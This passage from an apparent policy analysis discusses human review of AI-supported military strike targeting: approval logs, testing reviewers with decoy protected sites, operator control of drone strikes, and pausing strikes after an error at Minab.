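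Logs of who approved each target, and how long they looked at it, can help commanders during a war as well as investigators afterwards. An average review time of 20 seconds, or a month without a single rejection, would be a sign that approval had become a formality. A low rejection rate might also mean that the nominations were good, so a force would need to test its reviewers, for example by occasionally adding a known school or clinic to the queue, with safeguards to prevent a strike on it, and counting how often they reject it.

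Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to an operator, Air Force Times reports, and one representative said the purpose was to protect civilians. This safeguard works best when the operator can see a clear reason not to strike, such as children in a courtyard. It would have done little at Minab, where the military fired cruise missiles at coordinates it had prepared beforehand.

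Hudson proposes a rule that a grave error be followed by a pause, an independent audit and a public account. A pause in all AI-supported strikes would be difficult to sustain during a war, and an enemy could try to provoke one. A narrower version would suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, that would have meant holding off strikes on every site whose records were as old as the school's until somebody had looked at a new photograph of it.
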